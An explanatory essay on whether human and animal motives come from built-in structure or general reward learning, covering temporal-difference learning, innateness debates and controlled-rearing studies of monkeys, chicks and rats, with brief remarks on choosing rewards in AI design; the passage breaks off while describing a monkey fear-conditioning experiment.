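# Built-in structure and general reward learning in human motivation, and what they imply for AI design

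## Two accounts of where human motives come from

Human motives range from hunger and fear to curiosity, ambition and shame. Psychologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, AI researchers agree that people learn from reward, repeating what turned out well and dropping what turned out badly. They disagree about what is present before that learning begins, including which events count as rewarding, which lessons come easily and whom a child copies. Some think evolution supplied little beyond a good general-purpose learning method and a few bodily drives, while others think it supplied much more. Built-in structure is the usual name for anything in a learning system that precedes its own experience, whether wiring, rewards, learning rules or starting weights.

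A few months after starting at a new school, a seven-year-old girl might begin to care what her classmates think, even though no adult told her to. She might stop bringing a lunchbox they laughed at, and go over a remark somebody made when she is in bed at night.

One explanation needs only general learning. The girl starts with a few simple rewards, such as food, warmth, relief from pain and perhaps the fun of play, and an ability to notice what comes before them. Other children control access to many of these rewards. When they like her, they let her join the game and don't shove her, so their approval comes to predict good things and she starts to want it for itself. Behaviourists, the psychologists who explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement, called this kind of approval a generalized reinforcer, meaning something that has been paired with so many different rewards that it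 works whatever the child lacks at the moment. Their standard comparison was money, which a miser still wants even when he no longer spends it.

The other explanation is that evolution built in a concern for acceptance. Ancestors who lost the goodwill of their group also lost food and protection, so natural selection favoured mechanisms that track acceptance directly. The psychologist Mark Leary's sociometer theory, the subject of *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, treats self-esteem as an evolved gauge of acceptance. Signs of rejection lower it, and the drop motivates people to win back the regard of others. *The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) argues more broadly that the desire for lasting bonds is a fundamental human motive, since people form attachments readily under most conditions and resist breaking them. If that is right, the girl has to learn who her classmates are and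 what they laugh at, but she doesn't have to learn to care whether they accept her.

One experiment bears on the choice between these accounts but may not settle it. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave children a sheet with room for five stickers but only four stickers to put on it. The missing sticker was on a second sheet, which belonged to another child who would come later. Children who were alone took it in 24% of trials. With an unfamiliar child watching, they took it in 4%. The watcher was a peer and the victim was absent and anonymous, so neither fear of an adult nor hope of a returned favour explains the gap. Chimpanzees in a similar set-up "stole" at about the same rate whether or not a dominant male was watching (20% and 23%).

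This fits the evolutionary explanation, though less well than it seems to. A five-year-old has already had years of praise and scolding to learn from. The two tasks also differed in what the subject could gain. A child who stole got the star, whereas a chimpanzee that pulled the rope only moved food out of everyone's reach, so it gained nothing it might want to hide. Sensitivity to an audience also seems to grow slowly. The review *Audience effects* describes a sharing game, played with children from six to twelve, in which only those over nine responded to a watching peer. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, however, puts the first signs of pride at approval and shame at disapproval within the first year of life. Learning would produce slow growth, but unlearned traits can also appear late, as adult teeth do. Distinguishing learning from innate development takes sharper tests,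 such as raising animals without the relevant experience.

### Reward, value and prediction error

Both accounts use terms with exact meanings in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. A reward is a number that expresses how good an event is for the learner. A primary reward, or innate drive, reinforces behaviour without prior learning; relief from pain is a clear example. A value function is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow a situation, with later rewards counting for less. The reward prediction error is the difference between what the learner expected and what it got.

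Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, computes this error at every moment:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) and V(t+1) are the values of the current and next situations, and γ, which is between zero and one, sets how much future rewards count. The learner then adds αδ(t) to V(t), where α is the learning rate, to move its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence.

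Suppose that several days in a row the girl tells a joke, her classmates laugh, and then they pull her into a game. The laughter carries no primary reward, but the game carries a reward of 1, and nothing of value follows it. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and start both values at zero.

| Day | Error at the laughter | New value of the laughter | Error at the game | New value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
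| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Much later | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first day she learns only about the game. On the second, the laughter leads to the game, which already has a value of 0.5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the laughter begins to acquire value. The laughter's value eventually reaches 0.9, although the system contains no reward for approval. If the bell then rings just as the game is about to start, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, a disappointment.

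The evolutionary explanation changes this arithmetic only by giving the laughter a primary reward, say 0.5. If the games stop for good, the purely learned value of laughter fades to zero, while the value with a built-in reward settles at 0.5. This difference is hard to test in real life because approval hardly ever loses all its benefits at once.

Something close to this computation goes on in the brain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts a 1997 report by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague on neurons in the macaque midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Between 55% and 80% of those neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. Many laboratories have since replicated the core finding. But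 some dopamine neurons behave quite differently, and dopamine also supports learning without reward, which the formula does not account for. The formula is probably best treated as a good first approximation to part of the dopamine system.

The learning rule may itself be built in. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to stimulate a group of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related region of the forebrain, in mice that had not been trained on any task. The dopamine neurons downstream fired when the stimulation began, and their activity dipped when it ended, roughly as if they were subtracting recent input from current input, as in the formula. From the circuit, the team estimated γ at about 0.53 per second. The mice were not newborn, so the experiment cannot show that the circuit precedes all experience,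 but it does illustrate that a general-purpose learner needs specific wiring.

### Priors

Rewards determine what a learner pursues, whereas a prior, or inductive bias, determines what it readily believes. A prior is whatever makes the learner favour some conclusions over others before it sees the data.

Suppose a new classmate frowns while the girl is talking. A classmate who disapproves frowns 80% of the time, and one who doesn't still frowns 20% of the time, because of the sun or a hard sum. By Bayes' rule, a child who begins with a 10% expectation of disapproval should raise it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The same frown should take a child who begins at 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The first child would need three independent frowns to become at least as sure as the second is after one, and would then be at 88%.

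A prior need not rule out any conclusion. It changes how much evidence a person needs to reach one, and when evidence is scarce or mistakes have serious consequences, that can matter as much as a reward. A strong prior also need not be innate. A suspicious child, for example, may have learned suspicion at a rough school.

### Genes, culture and individual learning

Natural selection, reinforcement and culture all fit behaviour to circumstances. Skinner's *Selection by consequences* (1984) argues that in all three, the consequences of a thing determine whether it persists. Natural selection changes a species' genes over many generations. Reinforcement changes an individual's behaviour within a lifetime, often within minutes. Culture changes what a group does and passes on, over periods ranging from a few years to centuries. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, reprinted by the B. F.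 Skinner Foundation, Skinner noted that only individual learning is fast enough to watch from moment to moment.

The speeds of these processes help show which one could have produced a given trait. Writing is 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019) is too recent for genes to have built machinery for reading. Literate adults have such machinery, so it must come from culture and practice. Skinner gave a more general evolutionary argument for expecting a general learner. He argued that inherited behaviour works well only in conditions like those that selected it, and that a species that learns quickly has less need of it.

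All three may contribute in the girl's case. Selection may have made company pleasant, her culture makes that particular lunchbox embarrassing, and she learns from her own experience whose opinion counts. The cultural part is not built in, because it reaches her only through experience, even though it was in place before she was born and may feel to her as fixed as any instinct.

### Four positions

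Behaviourists held the simplest view, general reward learning, in which a few primary rewards and one learning method account for most of what people come to want. They argued that approval was not a primary reward because attention and approval were too recent in human history for evolution to have made them rewarding in themselves. Skinner's later paper *Selection by consequences* is hard to reconcile with this argument. It places social behaviour "within easy range of natural selection", because other members of a species are among the most stable features of its environment.

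The modern descendant of the view is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. A related hypothesis from 2021, "reward is enough", extends the idea to intelligence and all its abilities. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, but neither affirms nor refutes it outright. Sutton's hypothesis leaves largely open where motives come from, because a person with a hundred separately evolved social rewards, all added into one number, satisfies it just as well as a person with three. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) concludes that, if the hypothesis is true of people, evolution shaped our reward signals over millions of years, on a basis that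 is not obvious. General reward learning needs the further, contested claim that the rewards are few and simple.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who founded the best-known school of evolutionary psychology, have argued since the 1980s that the mind contains a large set of evolved, domain-specific mechanisms. Each handles one kind of problem, such as choosing a mate, acquiring a language or dealing with kin. They reject the "Standard Social Science Model", which Tooby and Cosmides (2015) describe as the assumption that the mind consists mainly of general-purpose learning and reasoning that treats every subject matter alike. On their account, infants everywhere have the same machinery, and cultures vary because different local inputs produce different adults. Steven Pinker popularized this view in *The Language Instinct* and *The Blank Slate*. Applied to the girl, it implies that besides a taste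 for approval, she should have special ways of working out people's social standing, which she would not use to reason about the weather.

A third group puts most of the evolved detail into the rewards and leaves most of the thinking to learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem (the cortex, striatum and others), which produces little of use at first, and a steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem), which is wired by genes and sends out rewards and other training signals. Adam Marblestone, who had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals, explains Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk. On this view, humans and squirrels have much the same learning machinery, but humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems differ.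 The theory has to explain how innate reactions attach to learned ideas. Marblestone imagines feeling shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, although no circuit in the brainstem can represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, called thought assessors, tie such ideas to innate reactions. Marblestone supports the theory but describes it as far from validated in its details. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed within the AI alignment research community, is similar but assumes cruder built-in rewards and leaves more to the accidents of learning.

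Heyes gives the largest role to culture. In this account, imitation, mind reading, language and even morality are "cognitive gadgets", specialised mechanisms that each child builds from social interaction through general learning. They spread because the people who had them taught more pupils, whether or not they had more children. Genes supply a starter kit: more tolerance of others and more pleasure in social rewards than our primate ancestors had, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger general learning and self-control. Heyes therefore disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides much more about how people think than about what they want. Heyes and Byrnes could agree on much about the girl's wish for approval, since both allow for an inborn social reward.

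Nobody in this debate believes in a wholly blank slate. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends innate structure, grants in *Innateness in Mind* that empiricists readily accept innate learning mechanisms, because "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn." Even Skinner, the usual candidate for the extreme view, did not hold it. In his foreword to the reprint of Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), David Palmer points out that Skinner discusses inherited behaviour at length in the book, and that neither John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, nor John Locke thought inheritance irrelevant. When two animal trainers, the Brelands, reported that inherited habits could disrupt trained ones, Skinner found their conclusions "plausible, and not disturbing".

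Researchers still disagree about how much is built in, of what kind, and where. The answers can vary independently. In Byrnes's account, the brain has an elaborate set of innate rewards but a cortex with rather little innate knowledge, so the account can't be classed simply as for or against innateness. A finding can also bear on only one part of the question. Newborns who look longer at faces have a built-in bias of attention, but it takes a separate argument to show that they find faces rewarding or know anything about what faces mean.

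AI designers also have to choose what to build in. A reinforcement learner has no goals until someone writes its reward function, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes is the user's task. Someone also has to choose its architecture, learning rule and starting weights, and each choice acts as a prior. Designers have had great success with simple general methods and large amounts of computing power, a pattern that Sutton named the "bitter lesson". In Asterisk, Marblestone says that the field has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has explored far less which signals a system should learn from. Engineers might hope to copy human social motives easily if those motives depend on a handful of simple rewards, but if they depend on hundreds of specific signals in the hypothalamus, someone will first have to identify those signals.

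## What "innate" means and how it is tested

Calling the wish for approval innate could mean at least four things: that babies have it at birth, that nobody learns it, that it develops in almost any environment, or that psychology has no explanation of where it comes from. Psychologists have never settled on one meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they published more than 600 books and articles on instinct in the United States and England alone between 1900 and 1920, and their lists of human instincts ranged from two entries to 110.

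In one of the four senses, an innate trait is "canalized", meaning that it develops in much the same way across a wide range of environments. In another, it is "psychologically primitive", the philosopher Richard Samuels's term for a trait that psychologists use to explain other things but cannot explain in psychological terms how a person acquired. Samuels adds that the trait must arise in normal development, because otherwise the definition would cover the belief some people acquire after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced their spouse.

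### Three hard cases

A trait doesn't have to be present at birth to count as innate, since most people would call puberty innate and it begins years later. Nobody learns to grow a beard, and hormones explain why it grows, so puberty counts as both unlearned and primitive. It is also fairly robust, although its timing responds to circumstances. Carruthers cites research linking a father's absence from the home to the age at which girls have their first period. The new motives that come with puberty are harder to classify, because a teenager's hormones and social life change together. Carruthers thinks it is extremely hard at present to separate what matures from what people learn.

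Chicks peck at small objects soon after they hatch, without being taught. Konrad Lorenz, who with Niko Tinbergen founded the study of animal behaviour known as ethology, regarded such behaviour as innate. Their main evidence came from the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher raises an animal without the chance to learn a behaviour and then checks whether the behaviour appears anyway.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953, partly by citing Zing-Yang Kuo's observations of chick embryos inside the egg. An embryo's head rests on its chest, so from about the third day its heartbeat pushes the head up and down. Later the embryo nods by itself, opens and closes its beak as it nods, and swallows the fluid that gets in. Lehrman thought pecking grew out of these movements. If so, a chick that has never seen another bird peck has had more than a week of something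 like practice before hatching.

Lorenz replied that all bird embryos have a beating heart under their heads, yet newly hatched songbirds gape for food instead of pecking. In 1965 he also offered a new definition of "innate". He argued that a behaviour that fits its environment contains information about that environment, much as a key does about a lock. The behaviour is innate to the extent that this information came from the animal's ancestors through natural selection. Ostriches, for example, hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground, whereas a woman who works with her hands gets her calluses from the work.

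Lorenz was probably right about pecking. The heartbeat may be necessary for pecking to develop, but it carries no information about grain, so it can't be what adapts the peck to the chick's food. But Lehrman was right that a deprivation experiment can show only that the animal did not need the particular experience the researcher withheld. Tinbergen came to agree, and wrote that the conclusion "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms".

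*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. One species digs a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while another digs only a short burrow. When foster mothers of one species rear pups of the other, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents. Newborn mice can't dig, so the behaviour isn't present at birth, but being raised by another species doesn't change it.

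Fostering rules out the parents as teachers, but a mouse could still learn from the digging itself. It might inherit something like a plan of the burrow, or it might inherit only a preference, so that it keeps digging until the tunnel feels right. If it inherits only the preference, the burrow has a psychological explanation and only the preference is primitive. The fostering result fits both possibilities, and the difference between them matters a good deal for a theory of motivation.

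"Not learned" is the most useful of the four senses for asking where motives come from. Carruthers adopts it, following another philosopher, Ritchie, who defines learning as any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules. Treating everything unlearned as innate gives odd results in some cases. *Innateness* notes that cuts and scratches are unlearned, though nobody would call them innate, and that a language acquired by swallowing a pill would be unlearned too. Unlearned traits can also change. People have a built-in dislike of bitter tastes, but many learn to enjoy coffee.

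The philosopher Paul Griffiths would drop the word "innate" because people who hear that a trait evolved tend to conclude that it must also be universal and fixed, which doesn't follow. *Conceived This Way* (2018) defends the distinction between innate and acquired traits as scientifically useful, because it makes sense to ask how much different factors contribute to a trait. Whichever view is right, researchers can avoid most of the confusion by naming the experience that an animal lacked.

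### Innate versus domain-specific

Whether a mechanism is built in is one matter, and whether it handles only one kind of problem is another. All four combinations exist.

| | Handles one kind of problem | Handles many kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Built in** | A desert ant's method of finding its way home | The rule that corrects expectations by prediction error |
| **Learned** | The region of cortex that literate adults use for reading | The habit of changing one thing at a time to find a cause |

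Carruthers describes an ant that leaves its nest in the Sahara, wanders until it finds food, and then walks almost straight back. It does this by keeping a running total of the direction and distance it has travelled, judging direction from the sun and estimating distance from its steps. This is learning, since the ant finds out where its nest lies, but the method works for nothing else.

Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, note that only literate people have a brain region specialised for reading. Children who played a lot of Pokémon developed regions that responded selectively to the game's characters. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for Pokémon, so a specialised patch of adult cortex is not, by itself, evidence of an evolved module.

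### Tooby and Cosmides's argument against a purely general learner

Tooby and Cosmides think that no purely general learner could have solved the problems that our ancestors faced. Their argument has three premises:

1. Success differs from one subject to another. What makes a good meal does not make a good mate, so a learner can't judge both by the same test.
2. Many of the consequences that matter to evolution are invisible within one lifetime. Children of siblings are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, but nobody could find this out by trial and error early enough to benefit. Only selection, acting over many generations, registers the pattern.
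3. The number of possible courses of action explodes. With ten options at each of ten steps there are ten billion sequences, and an animal that tried one every second would need about 317 years to get through them.

They conclude that a purely general learner would have died before learning enough, and that our ancestors survived because they had mechanisms with built-in knowledge of particular problems.

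The figure of ten billion assumes that the animal gets no feedback until the end. If it could tell after each step whether it had chosen well, it would need at most ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Temporal-difference learning provides roughly this kind of feedback, because events that lead to reward acquire value themselves, as the classmates' laughter did for the girl. Generic priors narrow the search further. A learner might assume that similar actions have similar results, or that a recent event is more likely to be the cause than an old one. Every learner needs some priors, since none can do well on every conceivable problem, but those priors don't have to be about particular subjects such as food or mates.

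An animal can use a single learning method to pursue several primary rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain, so the differing tests of success are a smaller obstacle than they seem.

Learning to avoid sibling mating is the hard case for a general learner, and no generic prior seems likely to help. But evolution could build in a feeling, perhaps a sexual aversion to people one grew up with, and leave the rest to learning. Tooby and Cosmides could fairly respond that such an aversion is itself a domain-specific mechanism, with its own cues. So the argument gives good support for some quite specific built-in rewards, but much less for the more distinctive part of their view, that people need specialised machinery for reasoning about each subject.

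Noam Chomsky made a similar argument about grammar. He claimed that the speech children hear does not contain enough evidence to determine the rules of their language, so they must start with some knowledge of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that, if he is right, every normal childhood is a deprivation experiment. Critics can always answer that the evidence was richer than it seemed, but researchers who work with animals can control what evidence the animals receive.

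### Monkeys that grew up without faces

Faces are a natural test for built-in knowledge because they matter to primates and look similar everywhere. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six to 24 months. Sugita reports that when the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. Each monkey then spent a month seeing faces of only one species. Soon afterwards, it could tell faces of that species apart but had marked difficulty with those of the other.

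This looks like a built-in interest in faces that experience then tunes, and Zador cites the finding as evidence of innate mechanisms. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. Staff wearing welders' masks raised three macaques by hand. The monkeys had toys, daily play and furry surrogates that moved, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. They saw no faces except in some pictures during test sessions, which began after three months and took up at most two hours a week.

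The team then scanned their brains. Normally raised macaques have four or five "face patches", regions of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, and these are in much the same places in every animal. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face responses or none. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were normal, and the hand-selective area was, if anything, larger than usual (311 cubic millimetres on average, against 202). The deficit was therefore specific to faces, the one category the monkeys had not seen. Arcaro and Livingstone add that even after the deprived monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

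On this account, the built-in structure is a map in which neighbouring points in the field of view project to neighbouring points in the cortex. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* describes this layout in newborn macaques, well before face patches appear at around 200 days. The parts of the map that handle the centre of the view respond best to small, curved shapes. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly fall on those parts, and a face patch forms there. The theory explains why patches form in the same places in different animals without supposing that genes specify a face. Monkeys that learned to discriminate human symbols also developed symbol patches in consistent places.

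The experiment alone can't rule out that the deprived monkeys had face patches at birth and lost them through disuse. For the reason Lehrman gave, it shows only that experience is necessary either to form the patches or to keep them. But nobody has found face patches in newborns, so there is little independent evidence that the monkeys had them at birth.

Sugita's main finding is compatible with the missing patches, because a monkey doesn't need face patches to look at faces. The normally raised infants in the 2017 experiment looked at faces months before their patches formed. A crude attraction to movement, or to a certain arrangement of round, dark shapes, could be enough to get an infant to start looking at faces, and this looking would then build the patches. Arcaro and Livingstone accept that newborn primates prefer to look at face-like images.

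But the experiments conflict over whether deprived monkeys prefer faces. In pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at faces and all three deprived ones looked more at hands. Arcaro and colleagues infer that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces bring them good things. They also argue that Sugita's summary overstates his results, since his deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. That criticism is fair, although a non-significant difference in a few animals doesn't show that they had no preference. The review *Face processing in animal models* still cites Sugita's study as evidence for a built-in response to faces, along with later work on three-week-old macaques that had never seen faces.

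The choice of comparison may account for some of the conflict. Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro and colleagues compared them with hands, which probably mattered most to monkeys whose carers all wore masks. A weak built-in preference for faces could show up in a comparison with ordinary objects but not in one with hands. It is less plausible that the preference faded from disuse, because Sugita found it in monkeys that had gone at least six months without seeing faces, whereas Arcaro's team began testing at three months. So there is strong evidence that primates must learn to process faces in detail, but the evidence on whether they must learn to be interested in faces is mixed.

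### Chicks that grew up with one object

Newly hatched chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally their mother, and try to stay near it. Biologists call this filial imprinting. It is well suited to study by controlled rearing because chicks can walk on their first day and survive without a parent.

In 2013 Justin Wood published an experiment on chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with a screen at each end. For a week the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees. In the second week Wood showed them this object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and recorded where they spent their time. The familiar object appeared from its old angle and from 11 new ones. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle the chicks were used to, so a chick that only matched images would often have gone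 to the wrong screen. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks chose correctly in 79% of trials with the old view and 69% with the new ones, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A chick evidently doesn't need to see many objects to recognise one from a new angle. It might have built-in knowledge of how solid things look as they turn, or it might learn this by watching one object turn for a week. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested whether learning could be enough by giving a general-purpose learner much the same visual input. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and recorded 80,000 images from its viewpoint for each rearing condition, or a little over two hours of video. They then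 trained vision transformers on the images. These neural networks divide an image into small patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, with no built-in knowledge of objects and very few assumptions about space.

The training had no labels. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, z, and the training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(t) = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }

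Here s(t, k) is the similarity between the lists for frames t and k, the sum runs over all other frames in the batch, and τ is a constant, which the team set at 0.5. The loss falls when a frame resembles the two that follow it, within 300 milliseconds, more than it resembles the rest. In a batch with six other frames, two of which are the next ones, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10, if all the similarities are zero. If the two neighbours have a similarity of 1 and the other four have zero, the loss drops to 0.24. If the network makes every frame look alike, so that all six similarities are 1, the loss is 1.10 again, so the network can't reduce the loss this way.

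The trained transformers matched or outperformed the chicks on the same recognition task, and they improved steadily with more images. Convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the transformers. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a generic learning system can learn this kind of recognition without hardcoded knowledge of objects or space.

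The result is impressive, but the system had more help than "generic" suggests, because its training objective builds in a prior that images close together in time show the same thing. Chicks may well share this prior, since in Wood's other experiments they relied heavily on smooth changes over time when learning about objects. The prior is also very general and would work as well for a hen as for a rotating shape. The experiment is therefore evidence against built-in knowledge of objects, but not against built-in learning rules.

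The scoring gave the transformers another advantage. To get an answer from a network, the team added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled images of both objects, which in the main test came from 11 of the 12 views. The chicks got no labels and had never seen the second object before testing began. In a fairer comparison without labels, the team counted whichever image the network reconstructed with less error as its choice. The network scored 62.1%, well above chance but below the chicks' average of about 70% over the same 12 views.

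The experiment also does not address why a chick goes to the object. A transformer has no preferences, and the virtual chick that gathered its images was programmed to keep the object in the centre of its view as it walked. The programmers in effect supplied the interest in the object, so the experiment tested only what a learner could do with the resulting images.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, came closer to testing the drive. They put 312 reinforcement-learning agents in the virtual chamber, where each agent controlled its own movements and received reward only for novelty, meaning input that was hard to predict or unlike what it had encountered before. Only 37% of the agents imprinted, compared with all of the chicks, which shows that a general reward can sometimes produce something like imprinting. When the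 other screen was blank, the chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and the agents spent 59%. From new views, 87% of the chicks could recognise the object, compared with 5% of the agents.

The agents had small visual networks, and a better general learner might close some of the gap, but learned reward can't easily explain the chicks' reliability. The image on the screen never fed or warmed them, so they had no obvious way to learn that it was worth approaching. The pull towards a conspicuous object is probably built in, and the chick learns what the object looks like. If so, an innate drive can rely on perception that is almost entirely learned, and a chick with a normal drive can spend its first weeks attached to a shape on a screen.

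## What reward can and cannot teach an animal

Most of what an older animal does depends in some way on reward and punishment, unlike a chick's pull towards the first object it sees. Many psychologists who studied this kind of learning once assumed that an animal could learn to link any cue with any outcome about equally easily. They expected a rat to learn that a light predicts sickness as easily as it learns that a light predicts pain. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (2022) calls this assumption the equipotentiality principle. Temporal-difference learning implies the same if one learning rate, α, applies to every cue and every outcome.

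### Taste and sickness

John Garcia came across a clear exception in the 1950s while studying radiation. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), low doses had little visible effect on rats except that they drank less, and only in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles instead of glass ones. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, which the rats came to associate with feeling ill. When he added saccharin to strengthen the taste, their drinking fell much further.

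Garcia and Koelling tested this with rats in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). The rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked, so they all experienced the taste together with the light and noise. The experimenters then made one group ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and shocked the feet of another. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. The difference can't be explained just by tastes being easier to notice, since both groups would then have learned more about the taste, or just by sickness being the worse punishment, since the ill rats would then have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did.

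Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining that it had too many treatments and others that it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats learned to avoid a pellet size paired with shock and a taste paired with illness.

A more serious problem, Domjan notes, is that neither experiment had a control group. Sickness might make a rat wary of all tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of all lights and noises, without the rat linking any two events. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but disappear within six hours. They then gave each rat a single trial, in which a light or a taste came before either sickness or shock, and the next day gave it the other punishment on its own. When they tested the rats several days later, all of them had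 experienced both punishments and differed only in which one had followed the cue. The rats almost stopped drinking if the light had come before shock or the taste before sickness. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

An adult rat might have learned from its meals that tastes have something to do with the stomach. To test this, Gemberling and Domjan used one-day-old pups. Pups can't see or hear at that age, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of smooth cardboard. The pups linked taste with illness and texture with shock, but not taste with shock or texture with illness. Unlike adult rats, they couldn't connect a taste with sickness that came hours later, and learned only when the injection came at once. Domjan grants that the pups could have learned the selective links from something before birth, but thinks a genetic basis is more plausible.

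Fewer than a dozen papers have tested all four combinations of cue and punishment, and Domjan's group wrote five of them. That is a narrow base for a result found in most textbooks, though the findings agree and the later experiments had good controls.

A general learning rule needs only a small change to fit these results: its learning rate must depend on which events are paired. Suppose sickness counts as −1 and the learning rate, α, is 0.5 for taste and sickness but 0.01 for light and sickness. After one bout of illness, the taste has a value of −0.5 and the light a value of −0.01. After ten, the light has still only reached about −0.1. Psychologists call such learning "prepared". The built-in part could be quite slight, perhaps only a tendency to connect illness with what the animal has swallowed, and pain on the skin with things outside the body. This supports Tooby and Cosmides's claim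 that animals don't learn about every subject in the same way, but such a tendency is much less than a separate mechanism for reasoning about poison.

### Animals that drifted away from their training

Keller and Marian Breland, the trainers whose reports Skinner found plausible, had been his students. They left the laboratory to train animals for fairs, shops and television, and by 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Most of the training succeeded, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the failures.

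They trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually with one food reward for every four or five coins. A pig did this briskly at first. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. This happened with pig after pig. A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, but when it had two it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box without letting go. About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule down a slide began dragging capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor.

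The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because each animal drifted towards the way its species handles food. Pigs root in the ground, raccoons rub and wash their prey, and chickens break open seed pods. The new behaviour took more effort than the trained one and delayed the food, so a learner driven only by reward should have dropped it. Instead, the drift became stronger when the animals were hungrier.

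The coin probably acquires value through general learning, because it predicts food, but that value doesn't determine what a pig does with the coin. If a pig treats anything that reliably predicts food somewhat like food, it will root at the coin, and a hungrier pig will root harder. On this explanation, the pig learns which object matters, but its response to the object is built in. The Brelands were reporting on a business rather than on controlled experiments, so they give few counts and no comparison groups. Their cases are still hard to reconcile with the idea that any reward can maintain any action.

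### Fear of snakes

The psychologist Martin Seligman argued in 1971 that people are prepared to fear things that endangered their ancestors. Phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are common, while phobias of electrical outlets are rare, although an outlet may be at least as likely to hurt someone now. This idea is easier to test in monkeys born in a laboratory than in people, because the monkeys have not heard about snakes.

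In earlier work, laboratory-reared monkeys with no fear of snakes soon learned to fear them by watching a wild-reared monkey panic near one. Cook and Mineka (1989) built on this work in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, testing whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers in the same way. They needed to show exactly the same panic in both cases, so they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the film so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting either to a smaller toy snake or to artificial flowers.

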